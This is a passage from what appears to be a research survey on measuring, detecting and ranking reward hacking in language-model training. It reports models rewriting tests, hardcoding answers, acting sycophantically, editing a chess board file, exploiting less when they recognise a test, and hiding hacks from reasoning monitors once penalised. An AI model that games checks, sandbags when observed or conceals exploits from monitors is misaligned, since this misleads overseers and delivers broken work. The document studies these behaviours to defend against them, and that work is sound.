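Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of coders and with ordered scales, such as ratings of how hard an exploit is to detect. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. For the two examples above, alpha also comes to 0.70 and 0.37, so a study with two coders, one yes-or-no question and no gaps has little reason to prefer it.

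Alpha is most useful when some coders have not coded every case. When Zapf and colleagues deleted half of the codes at random in simulations, alpha stayed within 1% of its true value. Fleiss' kappa, a coefficient for several coders that has to drop incomplete cases, was about 25% too low. Real gaps are seldom random, though. If coders leave the difficult cases blank, alpha will overstate their agreement, so the form should offer "undecided" as an answer.

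Cohen's kappa also requires coders to choose exactly one category. That suits a facet with a single answer, but not a scheme such as TRACE, in which one trajectory can have several labels. The usual solution is to treat each category as a separate yes-or-no question. Researchers can then average the kappas, or calculate a pooled kappa by averaging P_o and P_e across categories and applying the formula once.

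If the two samples above were two categories in one study, the average kappa would be 0.53 and the pooled kappa 0.65. Moons and Vandervieren cite a simulation in which pooling usually came closer to the true value. Pooling also works when nobody used one of the categories, which leaves that category's own kappa undefined. But neither figure shows that the coders barely agree on the rare category. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) shows that an overall coefficient can be broken down exactly into one figure per label, so researchers can easily publish both.

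Faceted coding classifies each behaviour by its target, action and flaw, and the combination determines whether two behaviours count as the same case. If coders agree on each facet 90% of the time and their disagreements are independent, they agree on all three for only 73% of behaviours. Disagreements probably cluster in difficult behaviours, which would make the true figure higher. Researchers who count or rank combinations should therefore measure agreement on the combinations as well as on each facet.

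### Agreement on TRACE

Deshpande and colleagues hired three software engineers to review the trajectories that a model had written for TRACE. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.776 on whether a trajectory contained an exploit and 0.820 on the type of exploit. Cohen's kappa compares two coders at a time, so these figures are presumably averages over pairs.

About half of the finished dataset is benign. If the engineers' answers were split the same way, a kappa of 0.776 means that two of them agreed on about 89% of trajectories. Independent coders who were each wrong 6% of the time would agree this often. If the same coders labeled a collection in which only 5% of trajectories contained an exploit, their kappa would be about 0.4. A lower kappa on natural training data would therefore not prove that its coders were less careful.

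Agreement was higher on the type of exploit than on whether one was present, even though there are many types to choose from. One reason is that the engineers named a type only after they had detected an exploit, which leaves out many of the doubtful trajectories. The generating model had also aimed at one named type each time, so the types may be easier to recognise than in real training runs.

The engineers accepted about 81% of the trajectories. If the final 517 are the accepted ones, they rejected roughly 120. Rejection rates were higher for subjective categories such as runtime manipulation and complexity gaming. Deshpande and colleagues also removed items on which the engineers strongly disagreed. This makes the benchmark cleaner but removes the borderline cases where coders most need a codebook's guidance.

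The researchers then tested whether models gave the same answers when they coded the same material three times. On average, the runs agreed on 90.1% of items, with a kappa of 0.795. Agreement was lowest for runtime manipulation (57.1%) and style manipulation (70.0%). Runtime manipulation includes filling a cache in advance and starting extra processes, both of which can be ordinary engineering. Style manipulation includes flooding a program with comments, which is an exploit only if the comments earn credit. In both categories, the coder has to judge attribution, often from a transcript that does not show how the score was calculated.

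Coding can be consistent but wrong. Repeated runs agreed perfectly on tool abuse, which includes searching the web for a solution, but tool abuse was among the categories where the models' descriptions matched the human labels poorly, with scores between 0 and 0.4.

### How well language models detect exploits

Models can code far more transcripts than people can, but their accuracy depends heavily on the material. In January 2026, Deshpande and colleagues tested six models on TRACE. The best, GPT-5.2, had a detection rate (measured as macro-F1) of 45% when it read one trajectory at a time. A coin toss would score about 50% on a set that is half benign. Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged a benign trajectory when it read them one at a time, but it missed a great many exploits.

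GPT-5.2's score rose to 63% when it read trajectories in groups and looked for the ones that stood out. Models did better when most of the group was benign. The rollouts for one training question form a natural group, so this method could suit data from early in training. It would work less well later if most rollouts exploit the reward by then, as in Wu and Tang's experiment. Grouping also makes the code given to one trajectory depend on which others the model saw, so the record should list the whole group.

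Models missed some exploits because of a difference in definitions. They often described badly built solutions as poor engineering rather than reward hacking, and the researchers counted this as an error. Under an inclusion test that requires credit and attribution, the models would sometimes have been right. Other misses were plain mistakes, as when a model called a trajectory benign because the user in it had accepted the work.

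In October 2026, Quan and colleagues reported much better results on RH-Detect. They showed six inexpensive models 5,021 responses, one at a time, and asked for the probability that the response was reward hacking. They counted a response as flagged if the model gave a probability of 50% or more. The table omits Grok 4.1 Fast because its provider withdrew it before the tests were finished.

| Category | Four stronger models | GPT-5 Nano | Responses, at most |
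|---|---|---|---|
| Reward tampering | 98.2–99.7% | 57.8% | 334 |
| Output style gaming | 90.8–95.3% | 66.2% | 2,261 |
| Deception | 89.8–92.1% | 90.4% | 407 |
| Evaluation gaming | 78.8–91.7% | 85.6% | 1,976 |
| Environment exploitation | 53.7–72.1% | 79.1% | 43 |

The figures for environment exploitation are very uncertain. With 43 responses, an observed accuracy of 72% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 57% to 83%. GPT-5 Nano's higher score there may partly reflect a general tendency to flag responses, since it flagged 35% of all clean ones.

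The four stronger models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, which consist of long transcripts of agents using tools, than on the other four sources. Qwen 3.5 Flash, for example, was 80.2% accurate on MALT and TRACE and 96.1% accurate on the others. The share of exploits that the models detected dropped more, by 25 to 28 points. The sources also differ in length, subject, mix of categories and labelling method, so tool use may not be the cause. The lower figures are still the relevant ones for coding agent transcripts.

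These accuracies also measure only whether a model noticed an exploit. Nobody asked the models to choose the category, so the results don't show whether they could code an action or a flaw. Stewart, Hodkiewicz and Li (2023) tested a similar skill in *Large Language Models for Failure Mode Classification*, using 22 standard codes for faults in industrial equipment. GPT-3.5 scored 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.81 after fine-tuning on about 500 labelled examples. Before fine-tuning, the model invented new codes even when given a list of valid ones, and used both "Fail to function" and "Failure to function". Software can now restrict a model to a fixed list, but the model still has to learn which cases belong under each code.

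Training a model coder does not always improve its performance on new material. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on all but one of their six sources and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each source. The model's ranking of responses improved for five sources but became much worse for the sixth, School of Reward Hacks. Researchers should test a model coder on each new source before relying on it.

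### Comparing models with people and with each other

Two coders can agree on most episodes even if one is biased towards a particular label. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), models and a person labelled the reasoning behind confirmed exploits according to whether the agent acknowledged, hid or disguised what it was doing. GPT-5.5 agreed with the person on 87.3% of 150 episodes, with a kappa of 0.699. But it labelled 35.4% of all 491 episodes as deceptive, while the person labelled 24.0% of the 150 as deceptive. Only one person coded the sample, so we cannot tell how much two people would have differed.

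Agreement can also vary between tasks in the same study. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three kinds of data-modelling task with a shortcut that raised the public test score but failed on hidden data. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then judged whether each agent had cheated. They agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.872. On one kind of task, where the labels were random and there was nothing to learn, the two models flagged 11.7% and 21.0% of runs, and kappa was only 0.52.

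Those figures imply that the models still agreed on about 87% of runs in the coin-flip task, so kappa fell partly because positive answers were rare. The rule was also harder to apply. Agents often read the test labels, but under the judging instructions this was cheating only if the final solution used the labels. A codebook would need worked examples of runs that used the labels and runs that only read them.

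### Why models make the same mistakes

On TRACE, the three best models agreed on 90.9% of items, with a kappa of 0.812. That kappa is higher than the engineers' kappa for whether an exploit was present, although none of the models had a detection rate above 63%. Much of their agreement must have come from missing the same exploits or raising the same false alarms.

Shared errors raise agreement and make it less trustworthy. Suppose two models each get 8% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, they agree on 85% of questions, and fewer than 1% of the agreed answers are wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, they agree on 94%, and about 5% of the agreed answers are wrong.

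The correlation in this example comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They had models choose the better of two answers and compared the choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate on one dataset, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The researchers convert a correlation ρ among n judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

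n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

These three models are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller open models, with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The task was not labeling exploits, so the exact numbers may not apply there.

Using models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, but also when they are individually accurate. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between frontier models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Adding five open models to six frontier ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote of the three frontier models from different companies was more accurate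 (93.3%) than that of the mixed group (91.5%).

Some apparent errors may come from the codebook. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), models applying rubrics agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Shared training is one possible reason. Another is that the human raters followed unwritten conventions, in which case every model that followed the written rule would differ from them in the same way. Researchers can test the second explanation by adding the suspected convention to the codebook and having the models code new cases.

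Whatever the cause, a person has to check some of the cases on which the models agree. In the example with correlated errors, someone who reviewed only the disputed cases would read about 6% of the questions and find none of the mistakes that both models made. A random sample of 100 agreed answers would contain about five of these mistakes.

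## Ranking categories with failure mode and effects analysis

Once coders agree on the categories, they can count how often each kind of exploit occurs, but engineers also have to decide which kind to fix first. An exploit that disables a test suite may need fixing before a more common one that only lengthens answers. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a standard engineering method for setting such priorities. A team lists the ways in which a product or process could fail, rates each one for severity, occurrence and detection, and uses the ratings to choose which failures to address.

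The US armed forces formalised failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in 1949, according to *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025). Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s (Barsalou, 2022, *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*). The international standard, IEC 60812 (*Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)*, 2018), covers software and human processes as well as hardware. Car makers and their suppliers use a handbook that two industry bodies, the American AIAG and the German VDA, published together in 2019.

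### From a car part to a reward design

VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) summarises the handbook's seven steps. The team plans the analysis, maps the system's structure, and works out what each part should do and how it could fail. It then analyses the risks, makes improvements and documents the results. The table applies the function and failure steps to an example from the handbook, the motor that raises a car window, and to the rewritten tests that Wu and Tang observed.

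| | Window motor | Reward design for programming |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Carry current between pairs of coils | Reward correct programs and no others |
| Failure mode | Sometimes connects the wrong coils | Rewards a program that fails the original tests |
| Effect | Motor turns too slowly and weakly | Training reinforces test rewriting, and the model delivers broken programs |
| Cause | The part that holds the brushes bends | The policy can edit the tests |

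The team then lists the existing controls. Prevention controls make the cause less likely, for example by grading with a copy of the tests that the policy cannot reach. Detection controls find the cause or the failure once it has occurred, for instance by comparing the test files before and after a rollout.

In this analysis, the reward design is what fails, because its function was to withhold reward from broken programs. The codebook's facets therefore carry over easily. The target is the part that fails, the flaw is the cause, and the action is what the policy does when the failure occurs. Visibility helps the team rate detection. FMEA adds the effect, which the facets leave out.

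Barsalou notes that the same event can be a cause, a failure mode or an effect, depending on the level the team is analysing. Accepting an invented citation is a failure mode of a judge, but it is a cause if the team is analysing why a finished model misleads users. The team has to choose one level first, or it will compare causes in one category with effects in another.

### The three ratings and their product

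Each rating runs from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. A detection rating of 10 therefore means that the controls would probably miss the failure. The traditional way to combine the ratings is the risk priority number,

RPN = S × O × D,

where S is severity, O occurrence and D detection. It ranges from 1 to 1,000.

*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) applies failure mode and effects analysis to a hospital process in which a model analyses scans and physicians interpret its output. Its scales come from a report on radiotherapy. The occurrence scale runs from failures in under 0.01% of cases to failures in over 5%. The detection scale runs from a chance below 0.01% that a failure goes unnoticed to a chance above 20%.

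They gave a hardware failure ratings of 5 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 1 for detection, for an RPN of 5. A model that is not robust to small changes in its input got 8, 3 and 10, for an RPN of 240. These numbers are illustrative, and the researchers warn against using them in a real analysis. They also show how a control changes a rating. A wrong prescription happens only if the model makes an error and physicians fail to notice it, so careful review justifies a lower detection rating for the model. Reducing that rating from 10 to 3 would cut the RPN from 240 to 72.

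A well-known fault of the RPN is that it can give the same score to exploits of very different severity. Suppose one exploit has ratings of 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection, and another has ratings of 3, 6 and 5. Both have an RPN of 90, although the first could do serious harm and the second is a nuisance. Some teams multiply only severity and occurrence, but this doesn't help here, because 9 × 2 and 3 × 6 are both 18.

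This problem arises because the ratings are ranks, but multiplying them treats them as quantities. The medical occurrence scale covers a 500-fold range of frequencies. If its steps are equal ratios, each step doubles the frequency. Yet moving from 1 to 2 doubles the RPN, while moving from 9 to 10 raises it by only 11%. Mercolli and colleagues themselves question whether multiplying the three ratings is meaningful.

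### Action priority

The 2019 handbook replaced the RPN with a table that assigns each combination of ratings a high, medium or low action priority. AIAG (2019) announced the change and new rating scales, and SAE International's standard *J1739* (2021) introduced the same method. IEC keeps the RPN but adds other ways to calculate it and a matrix-based method.

*FMEA Risk Analysis on the Basis of Action Priorities* analyses the table, which groups the ratings into bands (Panyukov, Kozlovskii and colleagues, 2022). In the version below, H is high, M is medium and L is low.

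| Severity | Occurrence | Detection 1 | 2–4 | 5–6 | 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | 6–10 | H | H | H | H |
| 9–10 | 4–5 | M | H | H | H |
| 9–10 | 2–3 | L | L | M | H |
| 7–8 | 8–10 | H | H | H | H |
| 7–8 | 6–7 | M | H | H | H |
| 7–8 | 4–5 | M | M | M | H |
| 7–8 | 2–3 | L | L | M | M |
| 4–6 | 8–10 | M | M | H | H |
| 4–6 | 6–7 | L | M | M | M |
| 4–6 | 4–5 | L | L | L | M |
| 2–3 | 8–10 | L | L | M | M |
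| Any other combination | | L | L | L | L |

The two exploits with an RPN of 90 now have different priorities. The one rated 9, 2 and 5 is medium, and the one rated 3, 6 and 5 is low. In the table, severity affects the priority most and detection affects it least. A failure with an RPN of 54 (9, 6 and 1) can have a high priority, while one with an RPN of 210 (3, 7 and 10) can have a low priority.

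When the priority is high, the team must improve the controls or document why the existing ones are adequate. When it is medium, the team should do one or the other, and when it is low, the team may. The levels therefore indicate how urgently a team should respond, and Panyukov and colleagues warn against reading them as amounts of risk.

The new method does not necessarily reduce work. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings and found that acting on high and medium priorities required about as many improvements as acting on every RPN of 100 or more. Teams would save work only if they ignored the medium priorities.

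### Ranking four categories

Four of the categories coded so far make a useful test of the ranking method: repetition under a length reward, self-praise to a judge, answers that satisfy a weak check, and changes to the check itself. Suppose a laboratory trains one model on mathematics, writing and programming. A program looks for repeated text, and a language model monitors the policy's outputs, actions and written reasoning. Neither is used to compute the reward. The policy can edit its tests, and there is no second checker.

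The medical scales are of little use here because their designers expected failures to be rare. Exploits that training has reinforced often appear in far more than 5% of rollouts, so nearly every category would get an occurrence rating of 10. The scale proposed below for this example has one rating for each band of the action-priority table, and its cut-offs are judgement calls.

| Occurrence rating | Share of rollouts credited for the exploit | Detection rating | Share of exploits that the controls miss |
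|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1% | 1 | Under 1% |
| 3 | 0.1–1% | 3 | 1–10% |
| 5 | 1–5% | 5 | 10–30% |
| 7 | 5–25% | 8 | Over 30% |
| 9 | Over 25% | | |

In the ranking, R marks a rating derived from a reported rate and J marks a judgement.

| Category | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak check satisfied | 6 (J) | 9 (R) | 5 (J) | 270 | High |
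| Changed check | 8 (J) | 9 (R) | 3 (R) | 216 | High |
| Self-praise | 4 (J) | 7 (J) | 3 (J) | 84 | Medium |
| Repetition | 3 (J) | 7 (J) | 3 (J) | 63 | Low |

Only three of the twelve ratings come from reported rates, and those rates come from different models. Helff and colleagues' training run ended with a gap of 3.5 points out of ten. If every answer earned either full reward or none, about 35% of rollouts satisfied only the weak check. Wu and Tang found rewritten tests in most rollouts late in training. The coded records for repetition and self-praise contain no rates, so the occurrence ratings for both are guesses.

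The reported detection rate is for agents that quit a test run early so that it looked like a pass, which the codebook counts as changing the check. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) summarises research that OpenAI published in 2025, in which a monitor that saw only the agents' actions caught 60% of these exploits and one that also read their reasoning caught 95%. The laboratory in the example uses a monitor that reads both, so it would miss about 5%.

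The detectors' accuracy on RH-Detect offers some guidance for self-praise and weak checks, but it is measured on both exploits and honest responses, so it does not show what share of exploits a monitor would miss. A program can easily find exact repetition, but the rating is 3 because the model may reword passages.

The severity ratings reflect direct effects. Repetition mostly wastes computation, whereas self-praise may persuade a user to trust a weak answer. An answer that satisfies only a weak check is defective but still receives a passing score. It is worse when the policy changes the check itself, because the score is then uninformative for every task where it does so.

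Indirect effects could justify higher ratings. Hubinger (2025) reports that a model attempted sabotage after learning to exploit real coding environments at Anthropic, although the researchers had first given it knowledge of such exploits. Mild exploits may also matter more than they seem to. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training a model on exploits that did minor harm raised its rate of successful exploitation from 28% to 78% on tasks involving serious harm. All the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so the increase may be smaller elsewhere.

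### Whether the order survives

To test the ranking, we can change one rating at a time, moving severity by two points, or occurrence or detection by one row of the scale. This gives 22 variations, because two occurrence ratings are already at the top. Ten of them change the order by RPN, and one more produces a tie. For example, lowering the severity rating for weak checks from 6 to 4 moves that category from first place to second.

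The division between the top two categories and the bottom two is much more stable. It holds in 21 of the 22 variations. The exception is when the monitor misses under 1% of changed checks, which then rank just below self-praise. Action priority changes in seven variations. These changes sometimes tie two categories but never reverse their order, partly because action priority has only three levels.

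These small changes understate the real uncertainty, because reported rates for one category can differ by several rows:

- **Different models.** GPT-5 took shortcuts on 0.4% of Helff and colleagues' puzzles and GPT-5 nano on 36.8%. Using the rate for GPT-5 lowers the occurrence rating for weak checks from 9 to 3, the RPN from 270 to 90 and the action priority from high to low.
- **Different instructions.** *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives its exploitation rate on impossible coding problems as 37.5%, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged exploits. The first rate corresponds to a rating of 9 and the second to 7, which would make the priority medium.
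- **Different access.** With a protected grader, tampering never raised a score in Cole and colleagues' 2,912 runs, so the upper limit on the rate is about 0.1% if the runs were independent. That is on the border between ratings of 1 and 3, and changed checks have a low priority with either.

The rate of exploitation can be very high when a model has access and cannot succeed honestly. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which models had to beat a much stronger chess engine. OpenAI's o3 hacked the environment in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. Both rates come from evaluations, not from training.

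The ranking applies to one model under one reward design. A laboratory that copied it would probably fix the wrong problem first, especially if its grader already uses protected tests. It would do better to copy the procedure and enter its own rates.

If a team knows both how often an exploit occurs and what share its controls miss, it can multiply those rates. If the model changes a check in 50% of rollouts and the controls miss 5% of those cases, 2.5% of all rollouts contain an undetected exploit. If it satisfies a weak check in 35% of rollouts and the controls miss 20% of those cases, the figure is 7%. Unlike the product of two ranks, these percentages have a clear meaning, and the team can weigh them against severity separately.

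### When the failing system learns

FMEA was developed for parts that do not search for ways to fail. Every rewarded exploit makes similar exploits more likely, whereas a bent brush holder in one motor does not make the next one more likely to bend. An occurrence rating for a policy in training is therefore only valid for the step at which it was measured. For example, exploitation under a weak judge rose during training, and so did successful test rewriting.

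A low initial rate also offers less protection than it would in a factory. R1-Zero's training produced about 5.3 million rollouts. At a constant rate of 0.1%, an exploit would occur about 5,300 times, and each success could start to raise that rate. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. If the framework works for exploits, teams could rate the pressure towards an exploit before it spreads.

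Occurrence can also depend on whether the model believes it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark. The rate for its predecessor barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, but they suggest that an occurrence rating based on a test the model recognises could be too low for ordinary use.

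Detection ratings change because engineers often connect a detector to the reward, as in the training of MiMo-V2.6. The only exploits that still earn reward are then the ones the detector misses.

Suppose 10% of rollouts contain an exploit, 9.5% in an obvious form and 0.5% in a form the detector misses. If the obvious form stops earning reward, training might eliminate it and raise the other to 4%. The detector would then flag no rollouts, down from 9.5%, but undetected exploits would be eight times as common. On the example's scale, the occurrence rating improves from 7 to 5 but the detection rating worsens from 3 to 8, so their product rises from 21 to 40. An engineer who updated only the occurrence rating would conclude that the problem had shrunk.

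Google observed a similar shift in a small training run connected with its work on Gemini 4 Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The run did not produce any released model.

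| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that counted suspicious terms would have shown a large improvement while the solutions got worse. If a monitor relied entirely on the model's admissions, its detection rating on the example's scale would have risen from 5 to 8. If the number of hacks rose in line with the 26%, every 11.2 unmentioned hacks at the start would have become about 46 by the end.

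The first and third measures are not interchangeable. On the same assumption, the number of hacks the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, so something else must explain most of the drop in terminology. The model may have disclosed its hacks more briefly or in different words.

Google also had a comparable run in which it hid the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline. The comparison does not show whether the penalty also caused the 26% rise, since exploitation often increases during training anyway.

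According to Naru News, OpenAI's 2025 research found the same problem in another model. Penalising the reasoning reduced the exploits but did not stop them, and the model's reasoning no longer mentioned them. This leaves a monitor with little evidence except the model's actions. The laboratory in the worked example could then miss 40% of changed checks, up from about 5%. The detection rating would rise from 3 to 8 and the RPN from 216 to 576, moving changed checks from second place to first.

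A team can limit the problem by keeping at least one detector out of the reward and basing the detection rating on that detector alone. The team still needs to know how many exploits it misses. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in command-line tasks so that a program can recognise every use of them. Comparing those uses with the detector's alarms would give the share missed without relying on a human or model judge. The result would hold only for exploits like the planted ones, and a policy under training may find others.

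## Testing transfer between tasks and kinds of exploit

A policy that learns to rewrite its tests may also become more likely to hardcode answers or agree with mistaken users, in which case protecting the tests will not be enough. Measuring this transfer also tests the taxonomy. If the categories are sound, training on one exploit should raise the rate of others in its category more than the rate of exploits in other categories.

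### The transfer matrix

Researchers can train a separate copy of a model on each exploit and then test every copy for all of the exploits. Let b_j be the rate of exploit j before training, and r_ij its rate in the copy trained on exploit i. The transfer ratio is

T_ij = (r_ij − b_j) / (r_jj − b_j).

The transfer ratio from exploit i to exploit j is the rise in j after training on i, divided by the rise in j after training on j directly. Suppose a model hardcodes test answers in 5% of its solutions. Training on hardcoding raises the rate to 65%, and training on test rewriting raises it to 35%. The ratio is 30/60, so training on test rewriting raises hardcoding half as much as training on it directly. The ratios for all pairs form a matrix with ones on the diagonal.

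Training on one task can improve results on another more than training on that other task directly, which gives a ratio above 1. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models trained to find loopholes in historical regulations scored more than 15 percentage points higher on two sets of invented regulations than models trained directly on those sets. That margin is for the best of several checkpoints, so some of it may be luck.

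A ratio is only meaningful with three controls:

- **An untrained baseline.** Some exploits, sycophancy in particular, are common before any training on them.
- **Training without exploits.** Another copy trains on the same tasks with the loophole closed. Its rate should replace b_j in the formula, because training can raise exploitation even when it rewards only honest work.
- **Equal optimisation.** The copies need the same number of rollouts and updates and the same drift penalty. Otherwise, a longer run can look like stronger transfer.

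The second control matters. Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024) found in *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on honest and harmless answers raised its rate of exploitation in most of their settings. They suggest that fine-tuning on almost any data can weaken a model's safeguards, and that the model may also have become better at answering that type of question.

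The wording of the test prompt can also change the result. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When asked to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B both found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of cases and Qwen under 5%. A matrix has to be measured without the request to show what models tend to do, because results with the request mostly show what they are able to do.

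*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling different mechanisms into one rate. It recommends reporting the number of independent runs, whether the model could inspect the tests, how outputs were classified as exploits, and whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is closed. Every entry in the matrix should include these details.

### A matrix for three exploits

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained policies on three kinds of exploit: sycophancy (abandoning a correct answer when the user disagreed), length bias (writing longer answers to get a higher score from a reward model), and code gaming (hardcoding outputs or manipulating test assertions). Each policy earned reward for a high score from a fixed reward model and lost reward when a second network, the Auditor, detected an exploit.

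The table compares these policies with others that trained directly on the measured exploit in the ordinary way, without the Auditor.

| Trained on | Exploit measured | Before training | After training | After direct training without the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code gaming | Sycophancy | 36.2% | 58.7% | 72.4% |
| Length bias | Sycophancy | 36.2% | 41.8% | 72.4% |
| Sycophancy | Code gaming | 4.2% | 28.3% | 61.3% |
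| Length bias | Code gaming | 4.2% | 22.6% | 61.3% |

Training on code gaming raised sycophancy by 22.5 points, although nothing in that training rewarded sycophancy. Training directly on sycophancy without the Auditor raised it by 36.2 points, so the transfer ratio is about 0.62. From sycophancy to code gaming, the ratio is 24.1/57.1, or 0.42. Training on length bias had a ratio of 0.32 for code gaming and 0.15 for sycophancy. These ratios are approximate because the directly trained policies did not have to evade a detector.

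Transfer from code gaming to sycophancy is almost the same size in percentage points as transfer in the reverse direction, at 22.5 and 24.1. The first has a higher transfer ratio because the denominator is the effect of direct training, which raises sycophancy less than it raises code gaming. The transfer ratio suits an engineer who wants to know how much of a sycophancy problem to expect. For comparing which exploit spreads most for the amount learned, the better denominator is the rise in the trained exploit in the same policy.

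Beigi and colleagues report that training on all three exploits had larger effects than training on any one, and conclude that experience with several exploits compounds. Length bias, for example, rose from 8.1% to 52.3% after training on it alone and to 78.1% after training on all three.

The experiment had an untrained baseline but no copy trained on the same tasks without exploits. If honest programming practice alone had raised sycophancy by 10 points, only 12.5 of the 22.5 points would come from learning to exploit, and the ratio would fall from 0.62 to below 0.5. The researchers also report that transfer accelerated once exploitation of the trained kind had levelled off, so the ratio depends on when training stops. These policies, unlike most, were trained to evade a detector, so ordinary training may produce less transfer or a different pattern.

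### Detectors group the exploits differently

Beigi and colleagues also tested whether an Auditor trained on one exploit could detect the others. They measured this by AUC, the probability that the Auditor rates a randomly chosen exploit as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest response. Guessing gives 0.5. Auditors scored 0.79 to 0.84 on the exploit they were trained on. They transferred well between sycophancy and length bias, scoring 0.75 to 0.77, but poorly to or from code gaming, scoring 0.55 to 0.62.

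Subtracting 0.5 from each AUC and dividing by the figure for direct training gives a ratio comparable to the one for behaviour.

| Trained on | Tested on | Ratio for behaviour | Ratio for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code gaming | Sycophancy | 0.62 | At most 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | Code gaming | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Length bias | Code gaming | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Length bias | Sycophancy | 0.15 | 0.78 |

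The pair with the weakest transfer of behaviour has by far the strongest transfer of detection. This is possible because the two measurements involve different networks. Transfer of behaviour depends on what changes in the policy, whereas the Auditor detects exploits from the reward model's internal activations, where code gaming forms a separate cluster from the other two exploits.

A laboratory may therefore need one set of categories to decide which detectors to build and another to predict what a policy will do next. The target facet would not provide either set here, because all three policies trained against a reward model and coders would give all three exploits the same target.

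Auditors that were better at detecting a kind of exploit were mostly also better at reducing it. When Beigi and colleagues used an Auditor trained on length bias to lower the reward for suspicious answers, sycophancy fell from 72.4% to 42.1%. An Auditor trained on sycophancy itself reduced it to 38.4%, while one trained on code gaming reduced it only to 54.8%.

### From altered tests to hardcoded answers

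Countdown-Code, the arithmetic game in which a model can delete the check on its own answer, allows a stricter test of transfer between actions. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the tests, including the roughly 1.2% that passed by cheating. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on 4,000 new problems. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96% of problems, almost always by replacing the checking function.

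The researchers then gave the models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, showed them up to three tests for each, and hid the rest. A language model flagged solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed values to pass them. This measured whether models that had learned to *alter* a checker, in the codebook's terms, would also *fit* one.

| Model | HumanEval, original model | HumanEval, after all training | LeetCode, after all training |
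|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 38% | 14% |

These are shares of the solutions that passed the visible tests, so they could rise because honest solutions became rarer. That effect would be small: if the number of honest solutions had halved and the number of hardcoded ones had stayed the same, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B would have risen only from 3% to about 6%. The model that flagged solutions is a larger source of uncertainty, since its agreement with human labels (kappa) ranged from 0.60 to 0.81.

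Nobody trained a copy to hardcode answers on HumanEval, so the denominator of the transfer ratio is missing. However, Khalifa and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with a penalty for solutions that passed by cheating, which partly substitutes for training without exploits. As they increased the penalty, Qwen2.5-7B's rate on HumanEval fell from 38% to 15%. At least 23 points of the 35-point rise over the original model therefore depended on the reward for cheating during reinforcement learning. The other 12 could come from the o4-mini solutions, exploitation that the penalty did not stop, or training in general.

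When the researchers also removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning and ran the same reinforcement learning, cheating on Countdown stayed near zero. Testing that model on HumanEval would provide the missing control.

### Learning from demonstrations

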